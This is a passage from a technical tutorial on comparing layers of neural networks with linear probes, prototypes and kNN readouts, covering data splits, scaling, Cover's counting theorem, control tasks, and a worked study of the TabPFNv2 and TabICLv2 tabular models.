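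Testing the layers on the same held-out examples also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one layer scores 90% and the next 89% on 1,000 images. If each score came from its own random sample, the difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points. With shared images, the difference depends only on the images that one layer gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first layer alone is right on 20 images and the second alone on 10, the standard error is about 0.55 points.

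Choosing settings requires a third portion of the data, separate from those used for fitting and scoring. Li and Subramani fit on 70%, choose settings on 10% and score on the remaining 20%. *From Behavior to Mechanism* has only 100 examples, too few for this, so it uses nested cross-validation. In each round, it chooses the penalty by running a second cross-validation on the fitting data, without using the held-out fold.

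Related inputs should be on the same side of the split. One dataset in the deepfake study supplies 32 frames from each video. If frames from one video were on both sides, a kNN readout could score well by matching frames from the same video, even at a layer with no general information about fakes. This would favour kNN over the other readouts, and probably early layers, whose representations are closer to the pixels, over late ones.

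### Scaling the activations

Researchers commonly leave the activations as they are, standardise them, or scale each vector to length 1. Standardising subtracts each activation's mean across examples and divides by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the fitting data alone, as in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), which computes them separately for every layer and applies them unchanged to the validation and test data.

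Without scaling, the accuracy of prototypes and kNN can drop at a layer where one direction accounts for most of the variance. Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activations per layer. In the first layer, reaching that share takes 402 directions. Euclidean distance in the middle layer therefore mostly reflects position along that single direction, which may be unrelated to the classes. Standardising helps if the direction is concentrated in a few activations, but if all of them contribute equally, they shrink by a similar factor and the direction stays dominant.

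Standardising also has a drawback, because it divides an activation that hardly varies by a tiny number, which can turn noise into a large part of every distance. Scaling vectors to length 1, or equivalently using cosine distance, avoids this but discards their length, which may differ between classes.

Standardising the inputs to a linear probe can raise its accuracy, but the gain varies by model. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) standardised each input before fitting linear probes at 325 layers, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The gain was over 4 points for two families of image networks but only 0.8 for a third, so the choice of scaling could change how the families compare. These inputs were the networks' weights rather than their activations, so the figures are only a rough guide to what to expect in a layerwise comparison.

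For kNN, Biloš and colleagues compared several distances at one late layer of TabPFNv2, an earlier relative of TabPFN-3. They measured how often kNN predicted the same class as the model, not how often it was correct. With five neighbours, Euclidean and cosine distance both agreed with the model on about 56% of rows. Whitening the representations first lowered agreement to 41%. Agreement rose to 72% when they applied shrinkage before whitening, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. The drop was therefore probably due to the covariance estimate and not to whitening itself.

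Euclidean distance can also hide a trend. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, tracked how much an image network's classes overlapped during training. Their measure showed no trend when they used Euclidean distance, and they suspected that the metric reflected the shape of the whole cloud of points more than the shapes of individual classes.

Papers often scale representations differently for different readouts. *LocaLeJEPA* standardises them for its linear probe but scales them to length 1 for kNN. Both choices are normal, but the gap between the two scores then reflects differences in both classifier and scaling. It is fairer to run all three readouts on the same standardised vectors and add cosine versions of prototypes and kNN as a second comparison.

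Some studies also reduce the number of dimensions. *To See or To Please* (2026) standardises the activations, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 128 directions with the most variance. This gives every layer the same width and removes much of the noise that harms kNN. However, PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a low-variance direction that separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe would then lose accuracy at that layer even though the layer's original activations contain the distinction.

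### Penalty, neighbours and examples per class

The same penalty λ has different effects on large and small activations, so it makes sense to scale the layers first. We can then fix λ for all layers or choose it separately for each one from the same list of values. A fixed λ is simpler and prevents selective tuning, but it may suit a layer with a few informative directions and make the probe less accurate on a layer that spreads the classes over many. Choosing λ per layer comes closer to the best accuracy a linear probe can reach on each layer, but adds some noise.

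For kNN, a small *k* captures fine detail but can let one mislabelled point or hub determine the prediction. Increasing *k* reduces the influence of such points but blurs small clusters. The size of the rarest class also limits *k*. If one of two classes has only five stored points, it can never win an unweighted vote among eleven neighbours. *LocaLeJEPA* tries *k* = 10, 20, 100 and 200 and reports *k* = 20 in the main text, so readers can check whether its ranking depends on the choice. If the best *k* changes with depth, using a single *k* will favour some layers.

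The prototype rule has no comparable setting. It needs fewer examples than the probe when the classes are round, so prototypes can look better than the probe on a small labelled set and worse on a larger one. Plotting the curves at two or three sample sizes shows whether this is happening.

Finally, the whole procedure should run several times. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains four networks and fits five probes to each, averaging over the probes before comparing networks. Refitting a probe on the same data shows only how much the result varies with randomness in the fitting, and it won't vary if the solver reaches the single minimum of a penalised logistic loss. Repeating the procedure with new splits of the data shows how much the result depends on the choice of examples. A claim about an architecture requires several networks trained from different random starting weights.

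### Cover's count of separable labellings

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts how many of the 2ⁿ ways of dividing *n* points into two classes a flat boundary can produce. This count gives the probability that a linear probe can fit randomly assigned labels. Cover credits the theorem to several earlier authors.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Consider first only boundaries through the origin in N dimensions, and let C(n, N) be the number of separable labellings of *n* points. Now add a point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension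 of freedom, so C(n, N−1) labellings have this property. Therefore

C(n+1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N−1)

A single point has two labellings, and repeating the step from there gives

C(n, N) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (n−1 choose i)

A probe with *d* activations and a bias is equivalent to a boundary through the origin in d + 1 dimensions, where the extra activation always equals 1. Substituting N = d + 1 and dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that the probe can separate. This share equals the probability of getting at most *d* heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

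For four points in a plane, no three on a line, the probability that a line can separate a random two-class labelling equals the probability of getting at most two heads in three fair coin tosses, which is 7/8. A line can therefore separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the exclusive-or labelling and the same labelling with the classes swapped.

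For a layer with 500 activations, the share falls steeply around 1,002 points:

| Labelled images | Share of labellings a flat boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 501 | 100% |
| 900 | 99.97% |
| 950 | 95% |
| 1,002 | 50% |
| 1,050 | 7% |
| 1,100 | 0.2% |

Half of the possible labellings are always linearly separable when there are twice as many points as adjustable weights, counting the bias. Cover calls this number of points the separating capacity. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the same limits, with every labelling separable when there are no more points than dimensions, and almost none when there are far more than twice as many points as dimensions.

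Suppose we label 600 images A or B by tossing a coin, then fit an unpenalised probe to the 500 activations from each image. The chance that the two classes are inseparable equals the chance of getting more than 500 heads in 599 tosses, which is over 16 standard deviations above the average. The probe will therefore almost certainly score 100% on these images. On new images that are also labelled by coin toss, its expected accuracy is 50%, because nothing in an image predicts its label. With real labels, the probe would almost certainly score 100% on the original 600 images too, so only held-out accuracy can distinguish the two cases. *From Behavior to Mechanism* has far more activations per example, with 8,192 activations and 100 labelled prompts.

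Cover also explains why a boundary that fits the training points perfectly can still be unreliable on new ones. He calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training points can put it in either class. With 600 randomly labelled points and 501 weights, nearly every new point is ambiguous. He notes that the problem is less severe for real classes, because their members cluster together and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes.

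The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on a line. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends it to data that occupies only part of the space. If all the representations lie in a 50-dimensional flat subspace through the origin, a boundary through the origin has a capacity of 100 points, however many activations the layer has. If they lie on a curved surface, the capacity depends on the number of flat dimensions needed to contain the surface, which is larger than the surface's own dimension. The layer's width therefore sets only an upper limit on capacity. But slight noise outside the subspace is enough to raise an unpenalised probe's capacity to that limit, since the probe can put very large weights on tiny differences.

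### Width and sample size on held-out data

Holding out data solves the problem of meaningless fits, but it doesn't make layers of different widths comparable. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes are round, with means four standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy is then Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% at any width. Linear discriminant analysis, which has to estimate the covariance as well as the means, has an accuracy of approximately

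Φ(2 √(1 − d/n) / √(1 + d/(4n)))

when *n* examples are available for *d* activations. Plain prototypes estimate only the means, so the factor √(1 − d/n) drops out:

| Activations | Examples | Discriminant analysis | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 500 | 600 | 77.1% | 96.6% |
| 100 | 6,000 | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 500 | 6,000 | 97.1% | 97.6% |

With 600 examples, the wide layer would score 19 points below the narrow one under discriminant analysis, although both separate the classes equally well. The accuracy of an unpenalised logistic probe follows a different formula, but it also falls as the width approaches the number of examples. This effect matters most in convolutional networks, where the width often changes with depth. We can check for it by adding examples or reducing every layer to the same width. If the difference between the layers shrinks, at least part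 of it came from estimation error.

### What each control rules out

The simplest control is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, 58 of the 100 answers belong to one of the two classes, so a readout that ignores the representation can score 58%. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, which lowers this baseline to 50%. The audio study uses macro F1, which also gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

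Running the same readout on the raw input tests whether the network contributes anything. If kNN on pixels does as well as kNN at layer 5, examples of the same class were already close together in the input, and the first five layers have not made the classes easier for kNN to find.

Comparing the trained network with a copy that has random weights, like the untrained digit network, separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Whenever Biloš and colleagues report a probe's accuracy, they also report this control, the majority rate and native accuracy. The control needs the same scaling and tuning as the trained network, because random weights can produce activations of a very different size.

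Shuffling the labels tests the procedure itself. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out that shuffling preserves the geometry of the representations and destroys only their association with the labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) shows that if the test labels are random and independent of the training labels, memorising the training labels cannot lower the expected test loss, so no readout should beat chance. A held-out score clearly above chance is therefore a sign of leakage, for example from choosing settings on the test data.

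*To See or To Please* ran this control on three models that process images and text. With random labels on 1,000 examples, the average accuracy across layers was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer exceeded 53%. Small deviations from 50% are expected, since accuracy over 1,000 predictions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With the real labels, which distinguished runs with an image from runs without one, the same kind of probe peaked at 99% or more. One shuffle cannot show how much scores vary by chance, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* repeats the entire procedure on 200 shuffles per layer and requires the real accuracy to exceed the resulting distribution of accuracies.

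### Control tasks and selectivity

A shuffled-label control doesn't show whether a probe relies on word identity alone. Many words are nearly always nouns, so a part-of-speech probe can score well on new sentences by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. Holding out sentences doesn't prevent this, because the same words appear in the training and test data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for a probe's ability to memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. A probe can learn this task only by identifying words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

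They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags but had a much greater ability to memorise. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, a common way to limit probes by randomly switching off activations during fitting, did not reliably help the neural probes.

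Ranking the layers by selectivity also reversed their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input. An untrained version scored 96.3%, almost the same as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6, so accuracy alone could make training seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer.

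Li and Subramani applied the method to 25 language models. Selectivity, a difference in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as the tense of a verb or the number of a noun. For the lemma, a word's dictionary form, it was close to zero, which they interpret as memorisation. But low selectivity is hard to avoid for the lemma, because the word almost determines it, and so the real task and the control both consist largely of recognising words. The low score therefore doesn't show that the representation lacks the lemma.

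The method also works for properties other than vocabulary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position to test whether the probe can distinguish success from failure within a position. Against the shuffled control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other on the AUC scale. Each control probe used the penalty chosen for the matching real probe.

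Malashin and colleagues use a similar control in vision. They group the 1,000 ImageNet classes into broad categories such as animals and artifacts, and compare the results with those for random groups of the same sizes. A network that can distinguish all 1,000 classes can also recover a random grouping of them, so high accuracy on "animal" does not by itself show that the network treats animals as a group.

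Selectivity depends on the control as well as the representation, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but must always have the same tag in the control, so the best model for the control simply memorises each word's tag. Selectivity was misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts a language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on the control and so appeared the least selective, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the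 representations, which penalises memorisation without tuning the probe for selectivity. For a layerwise comparison, selectivity is most useful for testing a specific shortcut, such as word identity or position.

### Signs that a comparison has gone wrong

An accuracy below the majority rate needs an explanation before anyone interprets the curve. In Biloš and colleagues' study, the majority rate averages about 50% over 49 datasets, but the probe's mean accuracy on TabPFNv2 is only 29% after the third block. Picking a class uniformly at random would average about 35%. A lack of class information in the layer would not normally explain such a low accuracy, since a well-fitted probe could still favour the most common class.

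One possible cause is a mismatch between the rows used for fitting and scoring. A probe fitted on context rows could learn to read the labels supplied with them, which the query rows lack. The study's main text describes fitting on context rows and scoring on query rows, while its appendix describes splitting the context rows into a fitting set and a scoring set. With the second design, the held-out context rows may also carry their own labels, which could inflate the probe's score. In a tabular model, the safest test is to fit and score on separate sets of query rows whose labels the model never received.

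Tuning on test data inflates scores in a less visible way. Suppose we try 25 settings that are all no better than guessing, and score each on 200 held-out examples from two equally common classes. Each score has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 25 scores will be about 57% on average. Picking the best layer on the test data has the same effect. *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* reports its best layer's accuracy on the same ImageNet validation images used to pick that layer, but there are 50,000 of them, so the inflation is probably small. The automated-driving study avoids the problem by choosing its learning rate on validation data and then reporting test accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

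Unequal tuning can determine which readout scores highest. If the probe gets the best of twenty penalties at every layer, while kNN is fixed at *k* = 5 on unscaled activations, the probe's lead may come only from the extra tuning. Each readout's main settings should be chosen on the same validation data, from a range wide enough that the best value is not at the edge.

### What a report must state

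Readers need the following details to judge or repeat a layerwise comparison:

- the network, its training seed or version, and its native accuracy on the same held-out examples
- the site at each layer, whether it comes before or after normalisation, and its width
- the token or pooling method
- the number of examples per class for fitting, choosing settings and scoring, and how related inputs were kept together
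- for tabular models, which rows carried labels when the network processed them
- the scaling and any dimension reduction, with the data used to estimate them
- the probe's loss, penalty and solver, and whether it converged
- the distance for prototypes and kNN, the value of *k* and the weighting of votes
- the values tried for each setting, and the data used to choose among them
- the majority rate and the scores on the raw input, a random-weight copy and shuffled labels, with the number of shuffles
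- any control task, and the shortcut it tests
- the number of splits, probe seeds and trained networks, and which of these the error bars cover

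## A worked comparison: two tabular models with equal accuracy and different geometry

In a May 2026 study, Biloš and colleagues apply all three readouts to two tabular models that are almost equally accurate. Native accuracy, averaged over 49 datasets, is 85.4% for TabPFNv2 and 86.4% for TabICLv2, and the two models predict the same class for 93% of rows. But prototype accuracy on the last layer is 85.4% for TabICLv2 and only 52.3% for TabPFNv2.

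### The models and the protocol

TabPFNv2 is the smaller model, with 7.2 million weights. It keeps a separate vector of 192 numbers for every cell of the table through all 12 blocks. In each block, a cell attends to the other cells in its column in one step and to the other cells in its row in another. The labels have their own column, which starts blank for the query rows. After the last block, a small decoder turns the query row's cell in that column into a prediction.

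Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) introduced TabICLv2, a successor to TabICL with 27.6 million weights, trained on more diverse artificial tables. The model first processes the table column by column and compresses each row into one vector. Only these row vectors enter its 12 main blocks, where the rows attend to one another. Biloš and colleagues number the main blocks of both models in this comparison L0 to L11, so L9 is the tenth.

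Their 49 datasets include 42 from OpenML, a public repository, and four artificial ones. Most have between 500 and 2,000 rows, and about half have two classes. Each random seed gives a different split of a dataset into 80% context rows and 20% query rows. They averaged every score over seeds (ten for TabPFNv2's probe, five for most other readouts) and then over datasets. The network is the same for every seed, so the results describe one released model of each kind.

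### A jump at the tenth block of TabPFNv2

The linear probe gives this curve for TabPFNv2:

| Site | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input | 39.4% |
| L0 to L2 | 28.7% to 32.0% |
| L3 | 44.6% |
| L4 | 52.2% |
| L5 to L8 | 44.5% to 47.0% |
| L9 | 78.0% |
| L10 | 79.8% |
| L11 | 60.2% |

Accuracy rises by 31 points between L8 and L9, then falls by 20 points at the last block. Biloš and colleagues describe L9 as the point where class structure crystallises. To check whether the penalty caused the jump, they refitted the probes on 45 of the datasets with five penalties, the largest 10,000 times the smallest. The jump was between 29.1 and 32.1 points every time, so the choice of penalty doesn't explain it.

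But nearly every layer before L9 scores below the majority rate of about 50%, which suggested a mismatch between the rows used for fitting and those used for scoring.

The input layer provides the best evidence for such a mismatch. Biloš and colleagues report zero there for three measures of how much the representations vary, which suggests that they measured the blank label cells of the query rows, all of which are identical. A probe has to assign identical vectors to the same class. If it had also been fitted on identical vectors, it would have chosen the most common class and scored about 50%. If it had been fitted and scored on context rows, whose label cells contain their own labels, it would have scored close to 100%. A score of 39.4% is consistent with a probe fitted on labelled cells and tested on blank ones, where its constant answer is more or less arbitrary.

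If so, the curve shows at which layer a query row starts to resemble the labelled rows of its class. Attention could produce this resemblance suddenly. When a query's label cell attends to context rows of class A, it receives a mixture of vectors derived from their label cells. A probe fitted on labelled cells can then classify the query as A, even if other readouts could have done so several blocks earlier.

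Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) avoided the mismatch in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of six tabular models including TabPFNv2. They moved half of the labelled training rows into the query set, so the model never received those labels, and fitted their probes on these rows. They also trained a separate decoder for each layer on artificial tables, with the rest of the model frozen. These decoders already performed well at early layers in all six models. In TabPFNv2, they reached full performance at intermediate layers where the original decoder was still improving.

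This is good evidence against treating the jump at L9 as the point where class information first appears. The comparison isn't exact, because their main experiments used only two-class tasks and their decoders were more flexible than a linear probe. They also measured how much further apart representations are between classes than within a class. In TabPFNv2 this gap jumped at layer 5, so the layer where the classes seem to separate depends on the measure as well as the model.

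### Early or gradual in TabICLv2

For TabICLv2, the kNN readout uses five neighbours and Euclidean distance. Prototypes gave almost identical results with Euclidean and cosine distance.

| Site | kNN | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw table | 77.2% | – |
| Row vectors entering L0 | – | 73.5% |
| L0 | 82.4% | 76.1% |
| L4 | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| L8 | 84.7% | 83.4% |
| L11 | 85.6% | 85.4% |

Between L0 and L11, kNN gains 3.2 points and prototypes gain 9.3. We would conclude from the kNN column alone that the class structure is almost complete after the first main block, but from the prototype column alone that the model builds it gradually through all twelve.

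Each conclusion is correct about what its readout measures. The blocks can rearrange classes that are already locally distinct until the class means are enough to tell them apart.

The linear probe scores 81.2% on the row vectors entering L0, 7.7 points more than prototypes score on the same vectors, and 85.9% at L11. Flat boundaries can therefore separate the classes fairly well from the start, but the boundaries halfway between the class means are in the wrong places, as they would be if the classes were stretched.

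In the earlier example of stretched classes, the within-class standard deviation was 3 for the first activation and 0.5 for the second. Suppose that successive blocks reduce the first figure to 0.5:

| Standard deviation of the first activation | Best linear rule | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A kNN readout would again stay close to the best linear rule, so its curve would show distinct classes from the beginning, while the prototype rule improved by 25 points. The class means never move in this example, so the prototype rule improves only because the irrelevant variation shrinks.

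Gong and colleagues found a related pattern in TabPFN-3. For each dataset, they counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance among query rows, and they measured the gap in similarity between the most similar class mean and the second most similar. The datasets that lost the largest share of their directions over the last three layers also tended to gain the most separation between class means. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if late layers remove variation that has little to do with the class.

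Such a change could also be close to linear. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced up to about 94% of the blocks in tabular models with a closed-form linear map and preserved performance. Whitening is also a linear map, and it can help prototypes a great deal.

The data also explains much of the high kNN score at L0. On the raw table, kNN already scores 77.2%, which is 27 points above the majority rate. At L11 it is 36 points above, so about three-quarters of the final advantage is present in the original columns. A kNN curve that starts at L0 can make the first block look much more important than it is.

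### The attention-weighted vote

Biloš and colleagues also tested a fourth readout, which uses the model's own attention weights. At L9 of TabPFNv2, a query's label cell attends to the label cells of the *N* context rows. Each of the six attention heads, which are separate copies of the operation with their own weights, gives context row *i* a weight α_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The vote for class *c* is the total weight on context rows of that class, averaged over the heads:

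p(c) = (1/6) Σ_h Σ_i α_i^(h) (1 if row i belongs to c, otherwise 0)

For example, suppose there is one head and five context rows, with these weights:

| Context row | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 0.20 |
| 3 | B | 0.15 |
| 4 | A | 0.10 |
| 5 | B | 0.05 |

Class A receives 0.60 and class B receives 0.40, so the vote predicts A. An unweighted kNN vote among the same five rows would predict B, by three to two.

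The rule resembles Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical method that predicts an average of known outcomes, weighted by similarity. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) uses this resemblance to explain a single attention layer, but presents it only as an intuition for models with many layers and heads. Some models compute such an average explicitly, as TabPFN-3 does in its final step. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* replaces a model's final prediction layer with one, so that users can see which training rows produced a prediction.

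TabPFNv2 has no such average in its decoder, so the vote can only approximate what the model does. The vote scores 80.4%, five points below the model's native accuracy, and predicts the same class as the model on 87% of rows. Its probabilities have an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's, but this falls from 0.93 on two-class datasets to 0.80 on ten-class ones. Biloš and colleagues call a rule a faithful substitute only if the accuracy gap is at most 3 points. The vote fails this test on the full set of datasets, although they report that it passes on those with fewer classes.

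The attention weights depend on a learned measure of similarity, which is why ordinary kNN can't reproduce them. Distance between rows in the raw table explained only 22% of the variation in the L9 weights on average. Distance between representations at L8 explained 48%, and four distance measures together explained 60%.

### Swapping the readouts

Biloš and colleagues then applied each model's best simple readout to the other model:

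| Readout | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Native accuracy | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Attention-weighted vote | 80.4% | 47.0% |
| kNN at L11 | 54.7% | 85.6% |
| Prototypes at L11 | 52.3% | 85.4% |
| Linear probe at L11 | 61.7% | 85.9% |

The vote uses L9 for TabPFNv2 and the block with the sharpest attention on each dataset for TabICLv2. Choosing the block with the best vote for each dataset instead raised TabICLv2's score only to 60.1%. TabICLv2's attention weights hardly correlate with distance at any block. After accounting for how close the rows were, Biloš and colleagues found no dataset on which attention favoured rows of the same class, and on 43 of the 49 it significantly favoured rows of other classes. Adding up labels by attention weight is therefore unlikely to work, whatever else the attention does for the model.

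Two earlier releases of TabICL gave the same ranking, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In the first of these releases, prototypes scored 82.8%, kNN 83.6% and the vote 59.0%, against a native accuracy of 85.2%.

Biloš and colleagues conclude that each model's layers and readout are designed to work together. TabICLv2 supports this, because all three readouts come within about one point of native accuracy at its last layer. The TabPFNv2 column is harder to interpret. The native decoder, a small fixed network that takes only the query's own vector, scores 85.4% from the last layer. That vector must therefore contain enough information to identify the class, even though the column might suggest that the layer has lost most of its class structure.

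A more flexible readout raised accuracy only slightly. On 42 datasets, Biloš and colleagues fitted a network with one hidden layer to the final representations of TabPFNv2. It scored 59.8%, compared with 58.2% for a linear probe on the same datasets. They write that it had the same hidden width as the original decoder, 192 units, but the weight counts that Balef and colleagues list for the decoder imply 768, so the test used a smaller network than intended. Both scores are so far below native accuracy that width alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

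The four readouts that fail at L11, including this network, all learn from the context rows and are then tested on query rows. The native decoder learned from query rows during the model's training. A query's final vector may contain its class in a form that the context rows' final vectors don't share, which would explain the results. Nothing in the model uses the context rows' output from the last block, so little in training would keep the two forms alike. The unused output can be only part of the explanation, because TabICLv2 doesn't use that output either and its context and query rows still match. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* reports that TabPFNv2 can be turned into a feature extractor whose representations are highly separable, which supports the view that the class structure is present.

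The geometric difference between the models is therefore real but narrower than it appears from the table. TabICLv2 places queries near labelled rows of the same class, while TabPFNv2 often does not at its last layer. The scores don't show that TabPFNv2's queries of different classes are poorly separated from each other. Fitting the readouts on some query rows and scoring them on others would test that.

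Even in TabICLv2, the simple readouts reproduce the model's choices much better than its probabilities. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, is 0.04 for the model, 0.12 for kNN and 0.46 for prototypes. The prototype probabilities come from the distances to the class means, so classes at similar distances get similar probabilities even when the nearest mean is the right one. A five-neighbour vote gives the true class a probability of zero whenever none of the five neighbours belongs to it, and its log loss is 2.84, compared with 0.30 for the model.

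### Making attention uniform

Biloš and colleagues tested whether TabPFNv2 depends on the vote at L9, since the vote's close match there doesn't show that it does. They replaced every attention weight at L9 with 1/*N*, so each query attended equally to all the context rows. On ten datasets, the model's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%.

The vote rule predicts this result well. With equal weights, each class's vote equals its share of the context rows, so every query gets the most common class. The accuracy after the intervention is close to the majority rate of about 50%, although that rate comes from all 49 datasets rather than these ten.

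But any other mechanism that uses L9 to bring information from particular context rows to a particular query would also fail if attention ignored the differences between rows. Besides removing the block's contribution, uniform attention adds an average of all the context rows to every query, which could disrupt the later blocks.

A second intervention also suggests that L9 attention is not the whole mechanism. Each block contains a small network, the MLP, that processes each vector separately after the attention steps. When Biloš and colleagues disabled the MLP in a single block, accuracy on the same ten datasets fell to an average of 41.5%, whichever block they chose. They accept that L9 attention is necessary but not sufficient. Balef and colleagues found much less damage when they skipped whole layers in their six models. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, while skipping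 a middle or late one did little or none. The two studies intervened differently, but such a large disagreement makes it hard to say how much TabPFNv2 relies on any one block.

TabICLv2 is much less sensitive to uniform attention. Applying it to the first main block lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and applying it to the last lowered accuracy by 0.2. With uniform attention in all twelve blocks, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 57.2%. No single block is essential, but accuracy depends on non-uniform attention somewhere in the stack.

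### Frozen and retrained probes after removing a block

Removing a block can destroy class information or move it. To distinguish these cases, Biloš and colleagues tested the altered network with a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned on the intact network, and a retrained probe, which they fitted again to the altered representations.

For example, suppose a layer's first activation is positive for class A and negative for class B, and its second is always zero. If removing an earlier block swaps the two activations, the frozen probe receives a constant input and performs at chance, while the retrained probe uses the second activation and is as accurate as before. If the removal had erased the signal, both probes would perform at chance.

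In TabICLv2, they removed each of the three column blocks that process the table before the rows become single vectors:

| Removed block | Native accuracy | Frozen, entering L0 | Retrained, entering L0 | Frozen, L11 | Retrained, L11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First column block | 83.6% | 58.3% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| Second column block | 84.9% | 65.5% | 80.6% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
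| Third column block | 58.3% | 55.5% | 75.2% | 70.4% | 60.2% |

Removing the third column block reduces the frozen probe's accuracy on the row vectors from 81.2% to 55.5%, but a retrained probe still scores 75.2%. Most of the class information that a probe can recover therefore remains, but in a different form. Biloš and colleagues infer that the main blocks can no longer use it because their weights, like the frozen probe's, are suited to the original form. The fall in native accuracy to 58.3% seems consistent with this inference.

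The first column block shows why this inference is risky. Removing it damages the frozen probe almost as much, lowering it to 58.3%, but native accuracy drops by less than three points. Attention in the main blocks compares query rows with context rows that have gone through the same change, so these blocks may not need the original coordinates. A failed frozen probe shows that the representation no longer fits the probe, but only native accuracy shows whether the rest of the network can still use it.

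The two L11 figures in the bottom row are also odd, because the frozen probe scores 70.4% and the retrained probe only 60.2%, though both are linear classifiers. A linear boundary with 70.4% accuracy therefore exists, and retraining did not find it. Biloš and colleagues take the 60.2% as a sign that the last layer no longer separates the classes linearly, but the retrained probe may have overfit its few hundred training rows, or the context rows may again be a poor guide to the query rows.

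For TabPFNv2, removing L9 lowers the frozen probe's accuracy at L9's output from 78.0% to 45.1%. This confirms that L9 makes the change the probe detects, but the result was nearly inevitable because, without L9, the probe receives roughly what L8 produced, and even a probe fitted to L8 scores only 46.7%.

### Patching and targeted attacks

Activation patching is another way to look for the parts of a network that matter. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted input, replaces the activations at one site with those from a clean run, and checks whether the right answers return. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels given to TabPFNv2 and found that patching L0, L5 or L9 alone restored accuracy completely. This result doesn't distinguish between the three blocks, because later blocks receive only the patched block's output, so replacing all the activations at any one site makes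 the rest of the run clean.

In TabICLv2, patching the third column block recovered only 4% of the lost accuracy. The model adds labels to the row vectors after this block, so the shuffled labels still enter the run after the patch. This is a simpler explanation for the low recovery than the paper's, which is the block's role in compressing the table.

They also tried to predict how each model would fail. If TabPFNv2 relies on a weighted vote and TabICLv2 on class means, they argued, both should be unusually vulnerable to attacks on distances and neighbours. One attack flipped the labels of context rows that are hubs. Another replaced each value by its rank within its column, which preserves the order but erases the spacing. They compared the drops over 24 datasets with those of a small neural network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees:

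| Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping hub labels | −3.9 points | −3.3 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Replacing values with ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −7.6 |

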